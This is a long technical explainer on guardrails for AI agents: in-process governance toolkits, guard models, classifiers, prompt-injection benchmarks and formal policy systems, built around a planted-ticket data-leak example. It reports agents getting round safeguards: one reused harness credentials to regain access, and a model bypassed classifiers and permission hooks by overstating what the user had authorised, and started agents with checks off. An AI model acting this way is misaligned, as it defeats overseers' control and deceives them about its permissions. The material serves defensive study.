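Messages between agents take longer. Verifying a signature takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, looking up a trust score takes less than 1, and the network adds 1 to 10. The first message between two agents also needs a handshake, which takes 10 to 50 milliseconds. Microsoft estimates a total of 5 to 50 milliseconds per governed message, but its component figures add up to a slightly wider range, from about 2 milliseconds when the agents have already completed a handshake to more than 60 for a slow first message.

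Speed is a weak reason to prefer an in-process layer. The agentgateway project reported latency under 0.5 milliseconds for its proxy, and both that and the in-process figure are negligible next to a model call that takes several seconds.

### Versions and unfinished parts

The toolkit reached version 4.1.0 on June 9, 2026. Version 4.0, released eight days earlier, merged 45 Python packages into five, so early adopters had to change their installations. Microsoft labels the releases a public preview and warns of further breaking changes.

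Some parts of the toolkit arrived later than the launch post suggested. In April, Microsoft listed execution rings, which give agents different levels of privilege, as the toolkit's protection against unsafe code execution. According to the version 3.6 notes, dated May 12, the rings had previously been stubs (placeholder code) and "now enforce real isolation boundaries". Anyone who evaluated the toolkit in its first weeks should re-evaluate it, and anyone relying on a feature list should check which version it describes.

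The next policy layer, version 5.0, replaces the toolkit's own rule engine with the Agent Control Specification. A harness can query it at each of the toolkit's eight points in the agent loop by sending a complete description of the situation. It is designed to return the same verdict for the same input, but part of that input can come from a classifier or language model that the harness calls first. If that model gives a different output for the same email, the verdict can change too, even though the rule is deterministic.

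### NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI

Two older in-process tools began as controls on what a model writes. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails keeps a chatbot on topic, makes conversations follow flows that developers write in a language called Colang, and filters harmful output. Guardrails AI checks whether a model's output fits a required structure and prompts the model again if it doesn't.

Microsoft's *Competitive Comparison*, based on the tools' documentation in early 2026, concludes that neither tool governs an agent's actions. Microsoft is a competitor, and its assessment is now most of a year old. The comparison is also questionable on at least one related product, since it says that LiteLLM does not check tool calls against policy before they run, although LiteLLM has a guardrail for that purpose. It is therefore poor evidence of how the two tools handle tool calls today, though it is reasonable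 evidence of how they started out. A team considering either tool should look in its current documentation for a check that runs before tool calls are executed.

The team should also ask whether that check tests permission or only format. Because a tool call is structured text, an output validator could inspect it and confirm that the recipient field contains a well-formed email address. An attacker's address would pass that test as easily as a customer's, so a governance rule has to decide whether the agent may write to the address.

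### What the check can take into account

The main advantage of working inside the program is access to context. The harness can supply the conversation, earlier tool calls, approvals and the user's history, as Microsoft explains in its announcement of the Agent Control Specification, so a rule can depend on what the agent has already read.

The support agent's harness tracks which ticket the agent is working on, so a rule could limit the customer lookup to the person who opened that ticket. If an attacker opened the ticket and planted an instruction in it to reply with customer data, the agent could fetch only the attacker's own record. A tool gateway would have to work out which ticket the lookup belonged to from its log of earlier calls.

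The new policy engine keeps no memory between calls, so a rule about the current ticket works only if the developer writes code to include the ticket in each request. The toolkit's established engine made little use of its position inside the agent's program. As of May 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that this engine did not connect sequences of actions, so it could miss data leaked through permitted actions. By then Microsoft had added a partial remedy, in which the agent declares its planned actions and the toolkit compares each later action with the plan. However, the option named "soft block" lets an unplanned action go ahead and only lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert.

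Similarly, governance code could inspect what goes into the agent's long-term memory, because that store often belongs to the same program. But none of the specification's eight points is a write to memory. A policy can still check the write if the harness treats memory as a tool. It can also examine the stored text later, when the harness puts it into a prompt, but by then any false information is already in the store.

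### One process and one trust boundary

Running inside the agent's process gives an SDK's check all this context, but it also exposes the check to the agent's code, which shares the same memory, files and credentials. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a structural fault in even the most capable governance tools, including Microsoft's toolkit. It says that nobody can audit or replace the policy engine and the agent independently of each other, because they share a trust boundary. It adds that hooks are optional and inspect only a tool's parameters, while a process that the tool starts may do more than those parameters suggest.

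How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. The model can't access the program's memory. If the support agent could only fetch tickets, look up customers and send email, a planted instruction could at worst make the model request those three tools, and the check would examine each request. The danger comes from code, since a malicious plugin loaded into the process could disable the check or alter its log. The agent's scripts are a smaller risk because they normally run as separate processes, but they may inherit access to the harness's files and credentials, and the check examines a script only before it starts.

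Microsoft has described such a failure in one of its own agents. The harness and the code the model wrote ran on the same machine, which also held the harness's credentials. When the agent's GitHub access expired, the agent used what it found in the harness's files to regain it. Microsoft concluded that better in-process checks would not have closed the gap, and its remedy was to move code execution outside the harness's trust boundary.

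Zou and colleagues want to go further by adding a mandatory layer outside the agent that ties each permitted action to the system calls it may make. Their diagnosis does not depend on whether that system succeeds. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) more modestly describes a runtime in which the model only proposes actions and the surrounding application authorises them. It claims no formal safety guarantees.

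In-process tools can be combined with other controls. Microsoft calls its toolkit "application-layer middleware" and recommends putting containers and network restrictions around it. Version 3.6 added a container image that runs the governance code as a sidecar, a separate service beside the agent. Microsoft also describes the toolkit as a layer between an agent and its tool servers, which is where a gateway sits.

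These measures solve different parts of the problem. A container around the whole agent limits the damage to other systems, but the check and the agent are still together inside it. A separate policy service protects the rules and the log, because compromised agent code can no longer rewrite them. But if the only enforcement point is a hook in the agent program, code that avoids the hook also avoids the service. Running scripts in their own sandbox, without the harness's files or keys, addresses the support agent's weakness most directly. The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that in-process governance is hopeless, but it supports the main objection, because the added protection comes from outside the process. A separate service also adds a network trip, so the 0.1-millisecond figure no longer covers the whole delay.

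### When the rules never load

An in-process layer can fail without any attacker. If a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, the program runs normally and the toolkit allows every action. Microsoft warns that its dashboard can show such an agent as "governed" even though the toolkit enforces no rules.

This behaviour is deliberate. The May specification requires every version of the engine to allow actions when it has no policy and to deny them when evaluation fails with an error. Several less obvious mistakes have the same result as an empty policy folder.

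| State of the configuration | What the toolkit does |
|---|---|
| No policy loaded | Allows every action |
| No rule matches and the default is unchanged | Allows the action |
| The list of allowed tools is empty | Places no limit on which tools the agent may use |
| A "deny" rule refers to a field the harness does not supply | Treats the rule as not matching |
| A tool has a name that the rules do not anticipate | Skips the rules written for the usual name |
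| The engine meets an unexpected error | Denies the action |

A spelling mistake is enough to cause the problem in the fourth row. For example, a rule that denies email when `recipient_domain` is outside the company does nothing if the harness names the field `domain`. The engine raises no error, so the fail-closed behaviour never begins. Agent identities can cause a similar problem. The Python and .NET versions use one prefix and the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions use another, so a rule that matches one prefix misses agents with the other.

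The specification is inconsistent about what should happen when external policy engines fail. Under one passage, if all of them return errors, the toolkit should apply the default action, which may well be to allow. Under another, an error communicating with an external engine must lead to a denial. A company that keeps its rules in Rego or Cedar should check how its version behaves by switching off the external engine in a test environment.

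Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* credits the security firm Periculo with identifying the risks from missing policies, permissive settings and unexpected tool names. Its main remedy is strict mode, which denies any action that no rule permits. Two commands, `agt doctor` and `agt audit`, report whether the components have started properly and which policies are in force. A catch-all rule can give similar protection. A Go example in Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, a copy of the project's introduction, allows one action and denies all others. All of this conflicts with the launch post's promise to make security "the default, not an add-on".

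Later versions have changed part of this. In the 5.0 policy layer, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* requires a denial whenever the engine fails. The alpha release also will not start if it has rules that would never be checked at any point in the agent loop, and it denies an action if a request for human approval times out. For compatibility, it still treats an empty list of allowed tools as no restriction. Its description does not specify what happens when there is no policy.

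The default can also depend on who wrote the framework integration. The Strands Agents integration denies any action that no rule matches, while the toolkit itself allows such actions by default. A team can check its own agent's default by starting the agent in a test environment without any policy files and requesting a harmless tool.

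## What do model-level guardrails do, and how reliable are they?

Model-level guardrails use a language model to make decisions that are hard to write as rules for a gateway or an SDK, such as whether the support agent's email properly answers a ticket. A developer can train the agent's own model to resist harmful or planted instructions, and a company can add a guard model that screens the agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions.

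### Training the agent's own model

A model that follows instructions well tends to follow them wherever they appear, so developers train models to rank instructions by source. In the usual ranking, often called an instruction hierarchy, the operator's standing instructions come first, then the user's requests, and then text from tools, emails and web pages. Developers train the model on examples where these sources conflict, which makes it more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction.

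Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on such conflicts. It used an automated system to produce planted instructions that targeted sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then fine-tuned the model to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. Google DeepMind reports that attacks then succeeded less often, with no significant loss on normal tasks. It also runs adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The training only makes some behaviour more likely and leaves no rule that anyone can inspect, so developers need such tests to measure its effect.

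The support agent shows why ranking by source is difficult. Its job is to act on requests in tickets, which come from the lowest-ranked source. If a customer asks for a copy of an invoice, the model should send it, so it can't ignore all instructions in tickets. It has to pick out the ones that serve the employee's task, and a planted instruction to send the invoice to someone else may look almost the same as the customer's request.

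The ranking also assumes that the user's text really comes from the user. An attacker can trick someone into pasting untrusted content into a request, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They are discussing systems that label text by its origin, but the problem applies equally to a trained ranking.

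Safety training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, including the user's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, describes a test with 61 malicious requests to a coding agent and 61 legitimate or dual-use ones. Anthropic ran each request ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others.

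Refusal training gives less protection against the planted email instruction, since the request is harmful only because of who made it. Forwarding a customer's record would be an ordinary task if an employee asked for it.

The training also affects how an agent behaves when another control gets in its way. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. They are still a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its permissions when deciding what it may do.

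### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model classifies text using a set of labels. Meta's Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard's input is a list of harm categories with descriptions, followed by the conversation to check. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category.

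Llama Guard's original label set had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. An instruction to forward a customer's record doesn't fit any of them well. An operator can write new categories without retraining the model because the categories are part of the input, but the model may apply unfamiliar ones less accurately.

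Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source tools for agents, says in *Introducing any-guardrail* that one of the biggest complaints about guard models is that they fit a company's own deployment poorly. It says the model's labels may not match the company's risks, or the company's text may differ so much from the training data that the model misses harmful content. A team that buys a "safety" model to stop prompt injection should therefore check that injection is among the model's labels.

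Behind the verdict there is usually a score. In Llama Guard, it is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" at the start of its answer. If $s(x)$ is the score for text $x$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

$$\text{verdict}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{unsafe} & \text{if } s(x) \geq \tau \\ \text{safe} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text. For example, a strict guard could block a customer who writes, "Ignore my last message and send the replacement to my new address," because this resembles an injection. Since most tickets are harmless, false alarms can outnumber real attacks even when the false alarm rate is low.

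Benchmark scores can hide a badly placed threshold. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector, Attention Tracker, that reached a perfect AUC on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of another set of attacks. AUC measures how well scores separate attacks from harmless text across all possible thresholds, but a deployed guard has to work at one threshold on the company's own text. A buyer therefore needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at that threshold.

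The two main kinds of guard model are small classifiers that developers fine-tune for a particular set of harms, and general language models with a prompt that tells them what to judge (LLM-as-a-judge). LiteLLM offers a judge that scores each request or response from 0 to 100 against weighted criteria and blocks or logs anything below a threshold. Another LiteLLM guardrail sends a decision model yes-or-no questions about each request. Changing the criteria or questions is easier than retraining a classifier, but the operator must still write them well.

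A proxy, an SDK or the model provider's own service can call a guard model. LiteLLM's gateway connects to dozens of guard services, while Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail gives Python developers one interface to different guard models. The caller determines what the guard receives. If a tool gateway sends it only the support agent's outgoing email, even an excellent guard can't compare the email with the ticket.

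### LlamaFirewall's three components

Early guard models mostly screened conversations. Meta's LlamaFirewall (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source framework for screening agents. Its PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for attempts to override the agent's instructions. AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model to check whether the agent's reasoning and actions so far still serve the user's request. CodeShield looks for insecure patterns in code the agent writes, using static analysis, which examines code without running it. This makes CodeShield closer to a set of deterministic rules than to a guard model.

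If a planted instruction in a ticket reads like an ordinary customer request, PromptGuard 2 may well miss it. AlignmentCheck could still catch the attack when the agent starts preparing an email to someone unconnected with the ticket.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two model-based components on AgentDojo.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Task utility |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 17.6% | 47.7% |
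| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without a guard. AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with PromptGuard 2. With both running, the agent completed about a tenth fewer tasks than with no guard. The test was static, meaning that the attacks came from a fixed set.

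In a separate test, CodeShield found 79% of the insecure code samples, and 96% of its warnings were correct. However, insecure code is different from malicious code, so CodeShield might find nothing to flag in a well-written script that sends customer data to an attacker.

AlignmentCheck relies on the agent's written reasoning to reflect what it is actually doing, and that reasoning may be becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its own reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. After testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also called for auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. A guard that also compares the agent's actions with the user's request is less vulnerable to this problem than one that reads only the reasoning.

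### Screening at two points in Claude's auto mode

By September 2026, for example, the model provider Anthropic had made auto mode the default permission mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier then screens the model's proposed tool calls and blocks potentially dangerous ones.

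Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. The design helps because a harmless-looking ticket can still lead to a suspicious tool call. But the two layers can still share a weakness. A planted request for an invoice might look like normal customer text on the way in and a normal customer reply on the way out. An attack that got past the probes would then be more likely to get past the classifier too, so multiplying the two failure rates would overstate the combination's safety.

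Anthropic tested auto mode in Claude Cowork, a product whose agent can operate a web browser, by attacking it ten times in each of 110 simulated environments. Without auto mode's safeguards, 2.64% of attacks against Fable 5.1 succeeded, in ten of the environments. With them, none did. The testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show how auto mode would perform against someone who kept adjusting an attack to get past it.

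### Injection results and the number of attempts

An attacker who can send one malicious ticket can usually send many, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with one hundred, as Narisetty and colleagues report.

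The September 2026 system card gives much lower figures for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's current benchmark of indirect prompt injection. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The two sets of results come from different collections of attacks, so the improvement over Opus 4.5 can't be credited entirely to the model. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the September figures may not apply to it.

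Gray Swan built the benchmark from public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents. It chose 1,804 attacks that worked across several models and placed them in 37 scenarios, with goals such as stealing private data, destroying files or making payments. On the same test, the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%.

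Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because they usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes from attacks tailored to other models. An attacker who concentrated on Fable 5.1 might do better.

The system card also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. For Fable 5.1, the table lists the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

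| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |

The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. The lower success rate is valuable to a company that expects occasional, unsophisticated attacks, but if a single success would expose the whole customer database, the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded matters more.

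Results also vary with the kind of work an agent does. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, that are almost the reverse of Fable 5.1's. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A buyer should therefore look for results from the kind of environment the agent will work in, and distrust a single overall score.

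OpenAI reports results for direct and indirect prompt injection separately. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). The later GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). If the indirect score counts single attempts, about one planted instruction in 35 succeeded. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

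PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one on which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, part of Google's newest generation. The benchmark consists of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but if the claim is right, it also implies that Gemini 4 Carbon has withstood the attacks in other known benchmarks.

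### When a safeguard switches to an older model

The high coding figures for Fable 5.1 result from a fallback to an older model. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic's products can pass a blocked request to an older model, which answers instead. For cybersecurity, the older model is Claude Opus 4.8.

Many of the coding attacks triggered the cybersecurity classifier. In the test with the stronger attacker, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled about 64% of the requests, including every attack that succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. With the original attacker, the fallback model handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response.

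A safeguard against one kind of harm therefore made the product weaker against another. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The pattern was similar in the browser tests without auto mode, where older models took over in about 16% of the attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. But on the benchmark of 1,804 attacks, the success rate was about the same with the fallback (0.06%) as without it (0.07%).

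The zero out of 2,826 is impressive but probably overstates Fable 5.1's robustness. It covers only the requests that the classifier let through, which may have contained easier attacks. Shade had also trained on earlier Claude models, which may have helped it more against an older fallback than against the new model. The combined figure is the relevant one for customers because the product includes the fallback.

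### What tests have shown since 2025

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, and most failed more than 90% of the time. Models have improved since then, particularly against attacks that testers wrote in advance, but adaptive attackers still get through.

In June 2026, AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested frontier models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content it should refuse. Attacks based on fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, with roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the successful jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, which usually needed only one or two rounds of revision. These tests used harmful requests rather than planted instructions, but they measure the same kind of trained resistance.

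Gray Swan's two versions of Shade provide an even clearer comparison, because both attacked the same model, Claude Opus 5, in the same 40 coding scenarios. The original version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. The stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. The probes reduced the second figure to 18.21%, although every scenario still had at least one successful attack.

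Anthropic considers this test unusually generous to the attacker. Shade practised on the same scenarios it later attacked, while a real attacker doesn't know the details of a company's deployment and risks detection with every attempt. These differences are a good reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast of real losses. They matter less for widely available agents, because an attacker can buy access to the same product and practise in private. Repeated attempts also carry little risk if nobody at the company reviews the alerts.

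### Why use a model's judgement at all?

The best reason to use model-level guardrails is that they can respond to the meaning of a request. In the test of malicious coding requests, the permitted tasks included scanning networks and looking for weaknesses in websites, which malicious users also do with the same tools. Mythos 5.1 mostly distinguished the permitted requests from the malicious ones by their purpose, which a rule based on the tool's name could not do.

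In a subtler example from Anthropic's tests on election-related requests, a user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 worked on the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would be just as useful outside the story. A filter for forbidden words would probably have blocked or allowed the whole request.

Judgement also covers harms that consist only of text. If the support agent used a permitted tool to send the correct customer an abusive reply or dangerous medical advice, only a check on the content could stop it.

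Model-level guardrails also don't need a complete list of permitted actions. Writing such a list is feasible for a support agent with three tools, but much harder for a coding agent that may need thousands of commands. A guard model can evaluate a command that nobody anticipated. It can also evaluate whether an agent preparing for a client meeting still has a reason to open confidential strategy documents, even when no attacker is involved.

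The same flexibility produces mistakes that are hard to predict. In another election test, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but as it refused, it described how to construct such a list.

### Why good results are not a guarantee

Narisetty and colleagues argue that the lack of a guarantee comes from how language models work. They compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the command's structure before adding the input, so that the database could not interpret the input as part of the command. This works because SQL has a formal grammar, which natural language lacks.

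By this argument, further training can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that they fail. A guard model has the same weakness because it also reads the attacker's text. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues).

They say that these defences don't always fail, and the 2026 results support this. A guardrail that reduces successful attacks from one in ten to one in a thousand is worth having. But that reduction is measured on particular attacks, whereas a deterministic rule against outside recipients blocks the email however the attacker words the ticket, provided that the email reaches the rule.

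Model-level protection can also change when a company switches models. Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious coding requests and 93.75% of the malicious computer-use tasks, while Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% and 85.71%. A company that moved from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 would therefore be better protected against malicious coding requests but less protected against malicious computer use, even if its own policy stayed the same.

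A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 19.47% of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 40.30% when it did not. Gray Swan found that some earlier results labelled "without thinking" came from runs in which the models had been thinking, because a default setting had changed. A company using the same models could easily miss such a change too. The company should record the model version, reasoning setting and fallback model with every injection test, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

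## What rules can these tools apply, and do the rules hold under attack?

A deterministic rule produces the same result however an attacker words a ticket, but it doesn't help if it permits what the attacker wants. Suppose a company lets its support agent look up customers and send email, with a separate permission for each. The planted instruction to email customer data to an outside address needs only those two permissions, so a policy that checks them separately allows the leak.

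Rules for agents differ mainly in how much information they need, from the name and arguments of one tool call to the purpose of the user's request.

| Information the rule needs | Rule for the support agent | Effect on the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One call's name and arguments | Look up one customer at a time, and send each email to one recipient | Allows the leak, one record at a time |
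| Earlier events | Send nothing outside the company after reading both a ticket and a customer record | Stops the leak, but also stops ordinary replies |
| Where the data came from | Send a customer's data only to the address on that customer's record | Stops the leak and allows ordinary replies |
| The user's request | Send only emails that deal properly with the ticket the employee assigned | Stops the leak if the judgement is right |

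The rule about the data's origin suits this leak best. It works even if the attacker opened the ticket, because the attacker's address isn't on another customer's record. But it also blocks the email when a customer asks the company to send an invoice to an accountant, and allowing that exception would require judging the request itself.

### Rules about a single call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks each tool call against rules about its name and arguments. In simplified notation, a policy for one ticket might be:

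```
allow get_ticket
allow find_customer when max_records == 1
allow send_email    when to == "dana@example.com"
```

As in Cedar, a "forbid" rule overrides any "allow" rule, and Progent blocks a call that no rule matches.

Nobody could write the last line before the agent had fetched Dana's ticket. Progent therefore uses a language model to write a policy for each task from the user's request and to propose changes as tool results arrive. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hostile tool result could lead this update step to relax the rules.

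Progent's answer is to check every proposed change. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

and an expansion if it allows any call that $P$ did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, works out which of the two it is. Narrowings take effect automatically, but expansions need approval. The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker fools the model that writes the policy.

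If the support agent starts with permission to email anyone, restricting it to Dana's address narrows the policy. If a planted instruction then leads the model to propose adding an outside address, that is an expansion, which the approver can refuse. Moving on to the next customer's ticket is also an expansion, because it permits a new recipient. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, but an agent that answered thirty tickets in one session would need an expansion for almost every ticket. The company could avoid this by starting a new session, with a new policy, for each ticket.

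Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

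The 1.0% comes from a setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee has no effect there, because nothing refuses an expansion, so the result depends on how well the policy-writing model resisted the benchmark's attacks. With updates turned off, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. That figure is arguably more reassuring, because the model wrote those policies before it read any untrusted content. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

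Even a perfect policy of this kind can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs. The third line of the example limits who receives the email but allows it to contain anyone's data.

### Rules about earlier events

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a rule language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a threshold and, if so, require the user's confirmation. A similar rule for the support agent could run when the agent is about to send an email, check whether it has looked up a customer and, if so, ask an employee to approve the email.

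Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which keeps a graph of everything that happened in a session. Each message, tool call and result is a node, and each link records that one event may have influenced a later one. Policies are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A rule that stops the support agent's leak would look like this, where `:-` means "if":

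```
outsider_text(E) :- ticket(E).
outsider_text(E) :- depends_on(E, F), outsider_text(F).

customer_data(E) :- customer_record(E).
customer_data(E) :- depends_on(E, F), customer_data(F).

deny(A) :- outside_email(A), outsider_text(A), customer_data(A).
```

The first two lines mark every ticket, and everything that depends on a ticket, as influenced by an outsider. The next two put a second mark on customer data and everything that depends on it. The last line blocks an outside email that carries both marks. Because the marks pass from one event to the next, the rule works however many steps separate the ticket from the email.

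Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule of this type on a GPT-4.1-mini agent that summarised documents and emailed the summaries. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE it sent none and still completed the legitimate task every time, but that task was to email an internal report to a colleague, which the rule doesn't prohibit. Almost every reply from the support agent goes to an outsider and draws on both a ticket and a customer record, so the same rule would stop it from doing its job.

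A larger test on AgentDojo measured this drawback by comparing two policies that FORGE enforced on a GPT-4o agent. The strict policy, taken from a system called FIDES, forbids consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The more precise policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its destination came from an acceptable source. The figures are averages over five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In every configuration, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

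| Configuration | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With a model choosing the allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| With the strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| With the more precise policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The two FORGE policies were about equally secure, but the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the more precise one. Even under that policy, the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. A company that can tolerate a few successful attacks might reasonably prefer the tool filter, which blocks fewer tasks.

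Rules can also help an agent complete more tasks. Palumbo and colleagues turned the written policies in τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, into FORGE rules. Averaged over three models, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The benchmark requires agents to follow these policies, and when FORGE blocked an action, it returned the reason so the agent could correct its mistake. In contrast, blocked agents rarely finished a task safely in the study of transaction agents by Dantas and colleagues.

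FORGE's records also limit how precise a rule can be. FORGE can't observe which parts of a conversation a model used, so it treats each reply as depending on the whole history. If the support agent reads Dana's record and then answers Lee's ticket in the same conversation, the reply to Lee counts as depending on Dana's data.

### Rules about where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this problem by tracking individual values. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the untrusted data. It writes a program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts or summarises what the program needs, but it can't call any tools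 that act on the outside world. For one ticket, the program might be:

```
ticket = get_ticket(ticket_id)
record = find_customer(ticket.sender)
reply  = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", ticket.text, record)
send_email(to=record.address, body=reply)
```

An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. It records that `reply` was built from the ticket's text and the customer's record. Before sending the email, it can check that the recipient may read that record.

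A planted instruction in the ticket can change the wording of the reply, but it can't add a second email, because the planning model never reads the ticket. If the program has several branches, the ticket can influence which one runs, but it can't create a new one. The policy on who may read the data is still necessary, because if the program took the recipient's address from the ticket's text, an attacker could supply the address without changing the program.

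According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

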